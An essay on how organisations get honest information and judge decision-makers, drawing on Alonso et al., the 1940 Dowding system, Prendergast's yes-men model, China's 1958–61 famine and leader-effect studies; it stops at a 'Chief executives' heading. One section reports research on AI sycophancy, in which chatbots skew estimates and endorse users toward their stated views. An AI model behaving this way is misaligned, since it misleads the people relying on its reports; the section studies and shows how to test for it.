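Local officers who decide quickly may get in one another's way, for instance by sending two convoys in opposite directions along a single-track road. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied when this justifies giving the decisions to a central office. Their model has two divisions, each with a manager who knows what would suit local conditions best, θ1 for the first and θ2 for the second. A division loses money if its decision (d1 or d2) is far from its local ideal or from the other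 division's decision. The total loss is

(d1 − θ1)² + (d2 − θ2)² + 2δ(d1 − d2)²,

where δ measures how much coordination matters.

Suppose the best delivery day is day 2 for the north and day 8 for the south, but it is cheaper for the lorries to travel together, and δ is 1. If each officer chooses his own district's best day, the total loss is 72. If they tell each other the truth and each then minimises his own district's loss, they choose days 4 and 6, and the loss falls to 16. A minister who knew both facts would choose days 4.4 and 5.6, for a loss of 14.4. Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from sharing information, and the small remainder comes from giving one person authority over both dates. If the officers cared equally about both districts, they would choose the minister's days without needing her to decide.

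If reports are honest, headquarters does at least as well as the local managers in this model. But managers may exaggerate their local needs because they expect headquarters to impose a compromise. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more, so managers exaggerate more to headquarters, but they become more truthful with each other. Alonso and colleagues find that, when managers exaggerate in this way, local managers do better whenever coordination matters little. They also do better however much coordination matters, unless it is the only concern, if they are only slightly biased toward their own divisions. The bias is small enough if each manager gives his own division's profit more than half of the total weight but no more than 17/28, which is about one and a half times the weight of the other's. Headquarters does better only when both the bias and the need for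 coordination are large enough.

Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors as an example of this kind of coordination. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's manager kept control of his own operations. The account of the committee's success comes from Sloan himself, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

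An organisation can be partly centralised. *Essays in Organizational Economics* (Rantakari, 2007) examines two divisions that depend on each other to different degrees. When the difference is large enough, it may be best for headquarters to make only one division's decision, or for one division's manager to make both. For example, a small district whose only road runs through its neighbour might do best to follow the neighbour's timetable.

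*Organizational Design and Environmental Volatility* (Rantakari, 2010) argues that a volatile environment makes it worthwhile to reduce the dependence between divisions, which in turn makes local decisions more attractive. Managers often hear that they should decentralise when conditions change quickly, but in its model, doing so without reducing that dependence makes performance worse. By this reasoning, the ministry should give each district its own lorries before letting it set its own timetable. These models leave out the time that messages take, however, so a central office might be too slow even where they favour one.

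### British air defence in 1940

People on the spot sometimes lack the local knowledge they need. In the summer of 1940, German bombers could approach Britain from anywhere between Norway and north-east France, flying at more than 200 miles an hour according to RAFFCA's *Understanding The Dowding System*. A British fighter pilot could see only a small part of that area. RAF Fighter Command, under Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, had to combine reports from the whole coast to learn where the raiders were.

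According to World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System*, Britain had 20 main radar stations by then, each able to detect aircraft 60 to 100 miles away, and 30 more that helped find low-flying ones. Observers on the ground also watched for aircraft. The radar stations reported to Fighter Command's headquarters by underground telephone line. Stations often gave different positions for the same aircraft, so staff in the headquarters' filter room compared the reports and worked out a single track before sending it on.

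History Skills' *Why the Dowding system was the decisive factor* describes how the information then went to one of four regional groups and from there to sector stations, which controlled the local airfields. The main decisions were divided roughly as follows.

| Level | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Fighter Command headquarters | Whether approaching aircraft were hostile, and which group should deal with a raid if this was unclear |
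| Group | How serious a raid was, and which sectors should respond |
| Sector | Which squadrons should take off, and where to direct them |
| Leader in the air | How to attack once the enemy was in sight |

Dowding could therefore be well informed about the whole battle without choosing a course for every squadron. The rooms also displayed the information so that people could take it in at a glance. MiGFlug's *The Radar Net That Won the Battle of Britain* describes a clock with a different colour for each five-minute period. Plotters marked each report on the map in the current colour, so everyone could see how old it was. A board of lamps showed which squadrons could take off in two, five or twenty minutes. Only the sector controllers spoke to the pilots, so pilots did not receive conflicting orders from different levels.

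Commanders had to keep some squadrons ready before they knew of a raid, because warning times were short. A raider flying at 200 miles an hour and first detected 80 miles out would reach the coast in 24 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that the report took four minutes to pass through the filter room, the group and sector took two minutes to decide, and the fighters took 15 minutes to climb. That would leave three minutes for takeoff. A squadron that could take off in two minutes would be in position with a minute to spare, while one that needed five would be two minutes late. A squadron that needed 20 minutes could not meet the raid in time unless someone had already ordered it to prepare.

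Reports reached controllers a few minutes late and were accurate only to about five miles. A raider flying at 200 miles an hour covers 13 miles in four minutes, so a controller had to send fighters to where it would be rather than where the map showed it. By day, pilots could make up for the remaining error by looking around, but at night they could see perhaps 1,000 yards. Fighters began to carry their own radar, but according to a despatch in The London Gazette, a controller on the ground still had to bring the fighter within three miles of the bomber, at roughly the same height. The RAF later introduced radar that let a controller see both aircraft on one screen and direct the pilot himself, which removed several steps between seeing the bomber and giving the order.

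Good information about the enemy did not settle every question of coordination. Keith Park, whose group defended the south-east, sent up squadrons singly or in pairs because he thought there was too little warning to assemble more. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the group to the north, wanted to use formations of three or more squadrons alongside Park's. By 7 September they were openly disagreeing. Neither could decide for both groups, so the commander above them had to settle the dispute.

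It is hard to say how much the system contributed to the British victory. Haynes, a publisher, gives interception rates of more than 90% late in the battle and about 30% in the earlier Battle of France, when the RAF had no comparable system. But it cites no source, and the two campaigns differed in many other ways. The timing argument is stronger evidence, because without warning from the coast, fighters not already in the air could not have climbed high enough before the raiders arrived.

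### Stating the aim and leaving the means

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, gives them the necessary resources, and leaves the means to them. Prussian officers developed this approach in the nineteenth century, and many armies now teach it. The minister would tell a convoy's leader to get food to the district hospital by Friday, because the hospital's stores run out that night, instead of ordering him to take the northern road at noon. If a road floods, he can choose another without asking. If he finds that the patients have moved to another town, he can take the food there, because he knows what it is for.

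The stated purpose partly serves the same function as prices in Hayek's market, by giving the person on the spot brief information about needs he cannot see. The minister still has to know enough to choose the right purpose, but she does not need hourly reports on road conditions. Stating a purpose suits decisions that depend on soft information or on facts that can change before an order arrives.

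Mission command alone would have worked badly for the fighter squadrons. A squadron leader told only to protect London would not have known where to find the bombers, or whether another squadron was already on its way to meet them. The sector controller knew both, so he directed the squadron until its leader saw the enemy. The leader then knew more than the controller and took charge of the attack.

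A commander who leaves the means to subordinates also has to tell them about any limits they cannot discover themselves. For example, two convoy leaders may each sensibly choose the same narrow bridge. The commander can prevent this by reserving the bridge for one of them or by making sure they can talk to each other.

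## Checking whether subordinates will report the truth

Fast reporting helps little if the people reporting misstate what they have seen. Suppose a district officer with a good telephone line to the ministry finds that the harvest is 60% of normal and tells the minister it is 76%. He doesn't want anyone to starve, and he has no preference about which district gets the grain. But his promotion depends on the minister's opinion of him, and he has heard that she expects about 80%.

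### Why subordinates agree with their superiors

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, attributes yes-man behaviour to how organisations reward effort. A superior wants her subordinates to investigate, but often can't objectively measure whether they did, so she compares a subordinate's report with her own impression. Agreement is a reasonable sign of effort, because two people who have both looked into something should reach similar conclusions. But rewarding agreement also gives the subordinate a reason to guess what she thinks.

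A simplified version shows what this does to the report. Let s be what the officer found, m the minister's own impression, and h his guess at her impression. If she rates him by how close his report is to m, his best report is

r = (1 − w)s + wh,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to his guess. If he has no idea what she thinks, w is 0 and he reports what he found, since that is also his best guide to what she will have found. If his finding and her impression typically differ by d points and his guess is typically wrong by g points, then w = d²/(d² + g²). The better he can guess, the less of his own finding he reports.

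A minister who knows that he does this can correct for it. She knows r, w and m, so she can calculate

(r − wm)/(1 − w) = s + (h − m) × w/(1 − w).

The result is what the officer found, plus an error that depends on how far he misjudged the minister's view. If he is as likely to guess too high as too low, the errors average out to zero, so she is not systematically misled. But she can't tell which way he erred in any one report, and that information is lost. In the table, the officer found 60, the minister's impression is 80, and d is 10.

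| His guess at her view | Weight on the guess | His report | What she calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (10 too low) | 0.5 | 65 | 50 |
| 90 (10 too high) | 0.5 | 75 | 70 |
| 75 (5 too low) | 0.8 | 72 | 40 |
| 85 (5 too high) | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |

A minister learns least from her staff when everyone knows her opinions. If an officer guesses her view to within 10 points, she is left with an error of 10, but if the officer guesses it to within 5, her error is 20.

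Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that conformity is likely to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can induce a worker to both make an effort and report truthfully. In theory, this removes the conflict between incentive pay and honesty, but a minister who promotes people on her general impression of them has no such contract.

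The officer in this model has no stake in the decision itself. Models of strategic advice add a stake by assuming a fixed bias b between the action the officer prefers and the one the decision-maker prefers.

The correction also fails if the minister believes what she hopes. Suppose the officer correctly guesses that she expects 80 and gives that guess a weight of 0.8, so he reports 76. Because she hopes for a good harvest, she assumes the weight is only 0.2 and calculates 75 instead of 60. Other officers who have heard the same rumour err in the same direction, so consulting more of them only makes her more confident. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how organisations can come to deny bad news when their members choose how to interpret and remember it.

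### False harvest reports in China, 1958–61

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, argue that something like this happened in China under Mao Zedong. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and move farming into large communes. He had already made the premier, Zhou Enlai, confess to excessive caution. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter, rose to the Politburo, so officials knew what Mao wanted to hear.

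They competed to report record yields. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest equivalent to about 15 tonnes a hectare, and by late September a claim from Qinghai had reached 64 tonnes. Claims for rice rose to about 450 tonnes a hectare. The country's actual average grain yield that year was about 1.6 tonnes a hectare.

Whole provinces exaggerated too. Fan and colleagues list 22, all of which reported more grain in 1958 than they had produced. Jilin, the most accurate, overstated its harvest by 13.4%, while Shandong reported 50 million tonnes when it had produced about 12 million, an overstatement of 307.8%.

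The leaders in Beijing knew that the figures were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, allowed for exaggeration and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, guaranteeing at least 375 million. According to later recalculations, the harvest was about 200 million tonnes.

The government based its policy on the estimates. Mao worried about what to do with the estimated surplus and proposed planting less grain, and the sown area fell by about 10% in 1959. Output fell by 15% that year, yet the state took more grain from the countryside than in 1958 and exported a net 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou,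 2016) cites much higher estimates of the total, from 36 million to 55 million.

Beijing had few other ways to learn the truth. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the reported record harvests. Leaders toured the provinces, but local officials staged what they saw. The national statistics bureau relied on local offices that answered to local leaders. Its director advised provincial statisticians to publish whatever pleased those leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them later.

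### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues use what each level of government did with grain to infer what Mao and provincial leaders knew in 1959. The state bought nearly all the surplus grain. It sent some to other provinces or abroad, and sold some back to villages that were short of food. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back. If both levels knew about a famine and wanted to relieve it, a province with a worse harvest should have sent less away and sold more back.

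The table shows how the two amounts changed for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Grain sent out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
| 1959 | no significant change | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | no significant change | 11 tonnes more |
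| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from the provinces that had suffered most. It did not do so in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already selling more grain back to their villages. Beijing started responding again only in 1961. Fan and colleagues find broadly the same pattern whether they measure the famine's severity by deaths or by missing births.

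The study is a preliminary draft, and its text contradicts its tables on whether population and procurement raise or lower transfers, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. A larger problem is that the test uses the government's actions as evidence of what it knew. A government that knew about the famine and chose to do nothing would have produced the same results.

### Other explanations of the famine

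Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared attribute the famine largely to inflexible quotas. Suppose two provinces each need 60 tonnes of grain. One normally produces 100 and must deliver 40, while the other produces 60 and delivers nothing. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the richer province keeps only 40 tonnes and the poorer one keeps 48. This explains why more people died in provinces that produced more grain per head.

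Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas had been more flexible before. When Hubei flooded in 1954, Beijing cut the province's quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain in. Inflexible quotas also don't explain why China planted less grain. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because a government that gets accurate information too slowly will leave its quotas unchanged.

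Another explanation is ambition. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee, and so had more to gain from promotion, took more grain than full members did. However, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned in a 2023 notice that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing leaders just above and just below the line between the two ranks, and found a difference three times as large as the average one.

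Fear may have mattered as well. The party branded nearly half a million people "rightists" in a purge that ran from 1957 to 1958. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), also still a draft, compares about 1,400 counties. In counties where the purge had claimed more victims, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. The paper finds no sign that the purge changed who ran the counties, which suggests that it worked by frightening the officials who stayed.

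The most serious objection is that Mao did receive warnings. Zhou found an April 1958 report from the Central Committee's own office that described severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. According to Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Mao condemned practices that had led to starvation and deaths in late 1958, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. *The Great Famine*, a popular history, describes visits to the countryside in early 1959 by the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, and by Chen Yun, a senior economic planner. Both concluded that the figures were inflated. Chen thought that the communes had deceived even the provincial officials. If so, those officials knew less than Fan and colleagues assume.

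In July 1959, during a party conference at Lushan, Peng wrote to Mao criticising the campaign and the false reports. Time's *No Dissent*, a first-person account, describes Peng and his allies as warning of famine, but Fan and colleagues say that his letter did not mention one. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), Mao urged his colleagues to listen to unpleasant words, but then warned some of his critics that they were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists" and said that the state would collapse if newspapers printed bad news every day. Peng lost all his posts, and every official in China could see what had happened to a man who told Mao that the figures were false.

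Bernstein concludes that Mao wilfully ignored what he had already learned, but Fan and colleagues think he would not have accepted millions of deaths among the peasants who were his main supporters. The evidence seems to change with time. The 1958 decision to plant less grain makes sense only if the leaders believed in a surplus, since even a ruler indifferent to hunger would have wanted grain for the cities. After Lushan it is much harder to tell ignorance from choice, because Mao had punished the people who could have informed him. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, objects to placing the blame squarely on Mao and the party leadership, although he agrees that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths.

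### When subordinates keep quiet

An officer can also mislead the minister by reporting nothing. Suppose one district in five has lost its harvest. If officers in those districts report the loss 90% of the time, a district that sends no report has only about a 2% chance of having lost its harvest. If fear reduces that rate to 30%, the chance rises to about 15%, but the lack of a report looks the same to the minister in both cases.

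The collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977 shows how quickly harm can follow when subordinates stay silent. Two Boeing 747s were on the same runway in fog. The KLM captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, began his take-off without clearance. His first officer had stopped him from leaving too early a moment before, but did not stop him again. The flight engineer had heard a radio message suggesting that the Pan American aircraft was still on the runway, and asked whether it had left. The captain answered emphatically that it had, and nobody challenged him further. The collision killed 583 people. Rank was only part of the cause, since two simultaneous radio calls had also blocked a warning.

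In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. This may be because first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct them. Captains may also take over in difficult conditions, which would raise their share of accidents even if first officers corrected them freely. Of the 15 crews for which the board had the relevant records, 11 were on their first day of flying together.

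Airlines responded to accidents like these with crew resource management, training that teaches junior members to speak up and captains to invite it. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of such training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it, and behaved differently in simulators. The studies could not establish whether the training prevented accidents, because accidents are so rare that a comparison would need an enormous number of flights.

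### AI advisers that agree with their users

AI advisers can distort information much like the district officer. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. As a result, models tend to flatter users or agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

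In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trains its next model on such ratings will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic.

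Chatbot users don't seem to make the correction that Prendergast's superior makes. In experiments that Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025, people became more extreme and more certain in their political views after brief conversations with agreeable chatbots, which they regarded as unbiased.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, with an AI system supplying further examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted whatever rule the participant had in mind. Participants who instead saw examples drawn at random found the true rule about five times as often. In the accompanying mathematical model, even a perfectly logical user who takes such fitted examples for an unbiased sample grows more confident without getting any closer to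 the truth.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so a minister should test the one she intends to use. This is easier than testing an officer, because an AI system can answer the same question in separate sessions with no memory of the others. Suppose she gives it the same harvest data in two sessions. When she says she expects 80, it estimates 76, and when she says she expects 60, it estimates 60. Her stated expectation changed by 20 and the estimate by 16, so the weight on her view is 16/20, or 0.8.

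### Signs of distortion

Invented figures are sometimes too neat. In Fan and colleagues' list, Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported a 1958 harvest of exactly 22.5 million tonnes, although their real harvests ranged from about 8 million to 11 million. A rough but honest estimate may also be round, but four provinces are unlikely to get the same figure by measuring.

Figures can also cluster just on the safe side of a limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues found this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, but independent measurements at the same factories were often well above it.

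A lack of bad news can also be a sign that subordinates are withholding it. When Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led units had more recorded errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Eight units are too few to be conclusive, but the finding is a reason not to rank districts by how few problems they report.

### Remedies

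The easiest remedy, which follows from Prendergast's model, is for the minister to ask for an officer's findings before she reveals her own view. If he doesn't know what she thinks, he can't slant his report to match. This works less well for a leader whose views are already public, as Mao's were.

She can also get information from people whose careers don't depend on the officers who report to her. Besley and Burgess found that Indian states responded more to crop losses where newspaper circulation was higher, which is some evidence for this. In China, when Mao learned in October 1960 of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, he sent colleagues to investigate and asked his own guards to report on their home villages. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961 and discovered how false the figures had been. The government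 reversed most of its policies, and grain imports rose from about 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths from the famine fell from 10 million to 2 million, though better harvests may account for part of the fall.

Audits have stronger evidence behind them. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told in advance that they would be audited. Engineers then dug up samples of the roads to estimate what they had actually cost. Unexplained spending was roughly 28% of the total in the other villages and about 8 percentage points lower in those that expected an audit. A ministry could similarly weigh the grain in a few randomly chosen warehouses, as long as officers know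 the checks will happen but cannot predict where.

The auditor must also have a reason to be truthful. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

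Audits work best on things that someone can measure again, such as grain or smoke. An audit can't detect a first officer's doubt about a runway, so the captain will learn of it only if the first officer feels safe enough to mention it. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others in aviation, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. People have used this protection and submitted more than a million reports, but we can't infer from that total how many accidents it has prevented.

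A leader's promise to welcome criticism is weak evidence that critics will be protected, since Mao made one in the same speech in which he turned on his critics. An assessor can learn more by checking what jobs the last few people who brought the leader bad news hold now.

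## Judging the decision-maker's competence

A minister who gets honest and timely reports may still lack the ability to decide well. Her past results are the obvious evidence of her ability, but they may be due to luck. If 64 equally able ministers each have an even chance of a good season, on average one of them will have six good seasons in a row, and a president looking for a new head of the relief ministry is likely to notice that one. Before treating a run of successes as a sign of skill, an assessor has to ask whether people get better at the job.

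### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed errors of judgement. Despite their opposite interests, the two psychologists agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between signs a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

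A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing a win. They put the prices of individual shares and long-term political events at the other extreme. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

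An airline pilot meets both conditions for most of the job. An aircraft responds to its controls in much the same way every time, and a pilot who has made thousands of landings learned within seconds how good each one was. The psychologist James Shanteau listed test pilots among the occupations in which he found real expertise. But a pilot may never have practised for a very unusual emergency. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and can't easily tell which are which.

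A chief executive gets quick feedback on some decisions and poor feedback on others. If she changes a price or reorganises a production line, she sees the effect within weeks. But she may buy a rival company only two or three times in her career, the results take years, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchase. She can therefore be an expert at running factories while still being a beginner at acquisitions.

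The same is true of a wartime leader. Success in battle is weak evidence of competence at deciding whether to start or end a war. An officer can learn what works from many engagements or realistic exercises, but a head of government makes that decision perhaps once or twice. The decision also depends on predicting how foreign governments will behave for years afterwards, which is close to the kind of forecasting at which Tetlock's experts failed.

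Feedback also has to be accurate. A minister whose officers tell her that every plan worked will gain confidence without gaining skill. Her own actions can also mislead her by producing the results she expected. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, a minister who sends a district less seed because she thinks its farmers are lazy will see a poor harvest and feel that she was right.

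How confident a candidate sounds is little help in judging her competence, and neither is her interviewers' confidence. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would do in combat, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Shanteau listed personnel selectors among the experienced professionals who perform poorly.

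A more informative test is to compare a candidate's decisions with those of a simple formula that uses the same facts. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the professionals in eight, and neither in the other 65. Much of the formula's advantage is that it treats the same case the same way every time, which people often fail to do. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 individual clinicians, and nearly all the formulas diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated.

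An assessor could give the minister old harvest files whose outcomes are known, and include a few twice under different district names to see whether her decisions change. If she does no better than a rule that divides grain in proportion to each district's shortfall, the ministry can use the rule for ordinary seasons. It would still need someone to notice when conditions change and the rule no longer fits.

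### How much depends on one appointment

An appointing body that cannot reliably tell good candidates from bad ones can still limit the harm a bad one does by dividing authority among several people, as in Sah's comparison with investment managers. Dividing authority leaves the average result unchanged if the body is in effect picking at random from one pool and the division itself brings no gains or losses.

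Suppose a country's wealth is 100, and a single leader has an even chance of adding 10 or losing 10. If four leaders each control a quarter of it and succeed or fail independently, each adds or loses 2.5.

| Change in wealth | Probability with one leader | Probability with four leaders |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| +5 | 0 | 4/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 6/16 |
| −5 | 0 | 4/16 |
| −10 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

The average change is zero in both cases. But the country loses the full 10 only if all four leaders fail, so the probability of that loss falls from 1/2 to 1/16, and so does the probability of the full gain.

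Even someone who cares only about averages has reason to prefer the narrower spread if large losses lead to further ones, as Sah warned. Say that a country that falls below 92 loses a further 6, because borrowing becomes very expensive and projects stop. The average result is then a loss of 3 with one leader and of less than 0.4 with four. The difference grows over repeated terms. If new leaders take over each term with the same odds, the chance of getting through three terms without losing the full 10 in any of them is 12.5% with one leader at a time and 82% with four.

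The argument reverses for a country that needs a gain of 10 to survive, because its chance of survival is one in two under a single leader but one in sixteen under four. As with reviewers who share a source, four leaders who follow the same doctrine offer less protection than the table suggests.

Defenders of concentrated authority reply that high stakes lead to better selection, since people take more care over filling one important post than many lesser ones. Imperial China relied on this idea for about two thousand years, and emperors sometimes examined the candidates themselves. Britain chose the members of its small colonial civil services in a similar way. Sah accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but doubts that it can achieve as much as its defenders hope. Once candidates know how the system works, more of them pass because of coaching. Selection methods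 change more slowly than the jobs they are for. Nobody can fully foresee which qualities a leader will need, and a larger group of leaders is more likely to include someone who has them.

In the example, a single leader would have to be selected well enough to have about a 60% chance of success to match the average result of four leaders picked at random, allowing for the extra loss below 92. To make the full loss as unlikely as it is with four leaders, the single leader would need a 94% chance.

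The effects of one appointment can also outlast the leader. In a model Sah describes, good managers are more likely than bad ones to choose good successors. The more appointments one person makes, the more the quality of the whole management depends on that person. The people a candidate has already appointed are therefore part of the evidence of her competence, especially if they have been in their jobs long enough to have records of their own.

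### National leaders who died in office

Sah's argument matters only if leaders differ in what they achieve. Ordinary changes of government are poor evidence of this, because a leader is more likely to lose office when the economy is already doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of illness or accident, drawn from the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death, and tested whether the change was larger than the country's usual variation in growth.

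Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero, as it should be if a successor is as likely to be worse as better. But the changes were unusually large. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% after his death. Jones and Olken use the size of the changes to estimate how much leaders differ. In simplified form, their calculation is

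θ = σ × √((J − 1)/T),

where θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average. The usual variation in a country's annual growth, σ, is 6 percentage points, and T is the five years over which they averaged. J compares the variance of the changes around deaths with what would be normal, and it came to 1.31.

The result is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make an economy about 16% larger after a decade. For autocrats, J was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain the ruler. The calculation assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

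Jones and Olken also looked for unusual changes five or six years before the deaths and, as expected, found none. Growth did not predict when leaders would die either.

Personal rule seems to allow both very good and very bad results, which makes its success stories easy to misread. Sah notes that people often cite South Korea and Singapore as proof that concentrated authority helps poor countries develop. Most developing countries of the period also had highly centralised governments, and all but a handful did badly.

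### Telling a leader's effect from chance

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, showed how easily chance can look like leadership. They shuffled the order in which each large American city's mayors had served, keeping the length of each term. On average, the shuffled terms appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment, the same as the real terms. If a city declines for 30 years, all its mayors during that time will seem bad, regardless of who they were.

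The same test gave stronger evidence that national leaders make a difference. Their real terms accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% when Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms, and only three of 1,000 shuffles accounted for more than the real order. Berry and Fowler used simulations to interpret that gap, and estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. By this estimate, a leader one standard deviation above average again adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This agreement supports Jones and Olken's result, which rests on only 57 deaths and might partly reflect the disruption that a sudden death causes.

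Berry and Fowler found leader effects of similar size in countries that had always been autocracies and in those that had switched, though the result for the always-autocratic countries narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They found no leader effects in countries that had always been democracies. Democratic leaders may still have influence, since elections may keep out the worst candidates and leave a group whose members perform about equally well.

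An appointing body can know that leaders differ without knowing which ones are good. *Leader Value Added* estimates the contributions of individual national leaders and finds that few are statistically significant, and that significant ones are no more common in non-democracies than in democracies. It also finds that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a measure of the leader's contribution.

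A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that leaders' true contributions vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points of annual growth, that growth also varies by 6 points from year to year for other reasons, and that a country grew 3 points a year faster than usual during a leader's n years in office. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the leader's own contribution is

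3 × 1.5²/(1.5² + 6²/n).

| Years in office | Estimated contribution | Chance that the leader is better than average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 points | 71% |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 84% |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 95% |

After five excellent years, there is still a 29% chance that the leader is worse than average. This figure is too low, because the calculation treats each year's luck as independent, and real booms and slumps tend to last.

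Sport has clearer goals and more frequent results than government, but it still takes years to identify a good coach. Berry and Fowler found that coaches in American professional football do affect results. They also simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and in 62% of them at least one coach matched the best first season in the real league's history. No real coach's record could be distinguished from luck until he had served five seasons. Bill Belichick's record over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots could be, because only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced one as good over the same period. Berry and Fowler compared him with the luckiest coach in each simulated league, because his record is the only reason people talk about him. An appointing body that has picked the best record from a long list of candidates should likewise compare it with the best record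 that luck alone would produce among that many people.

### Chief executives

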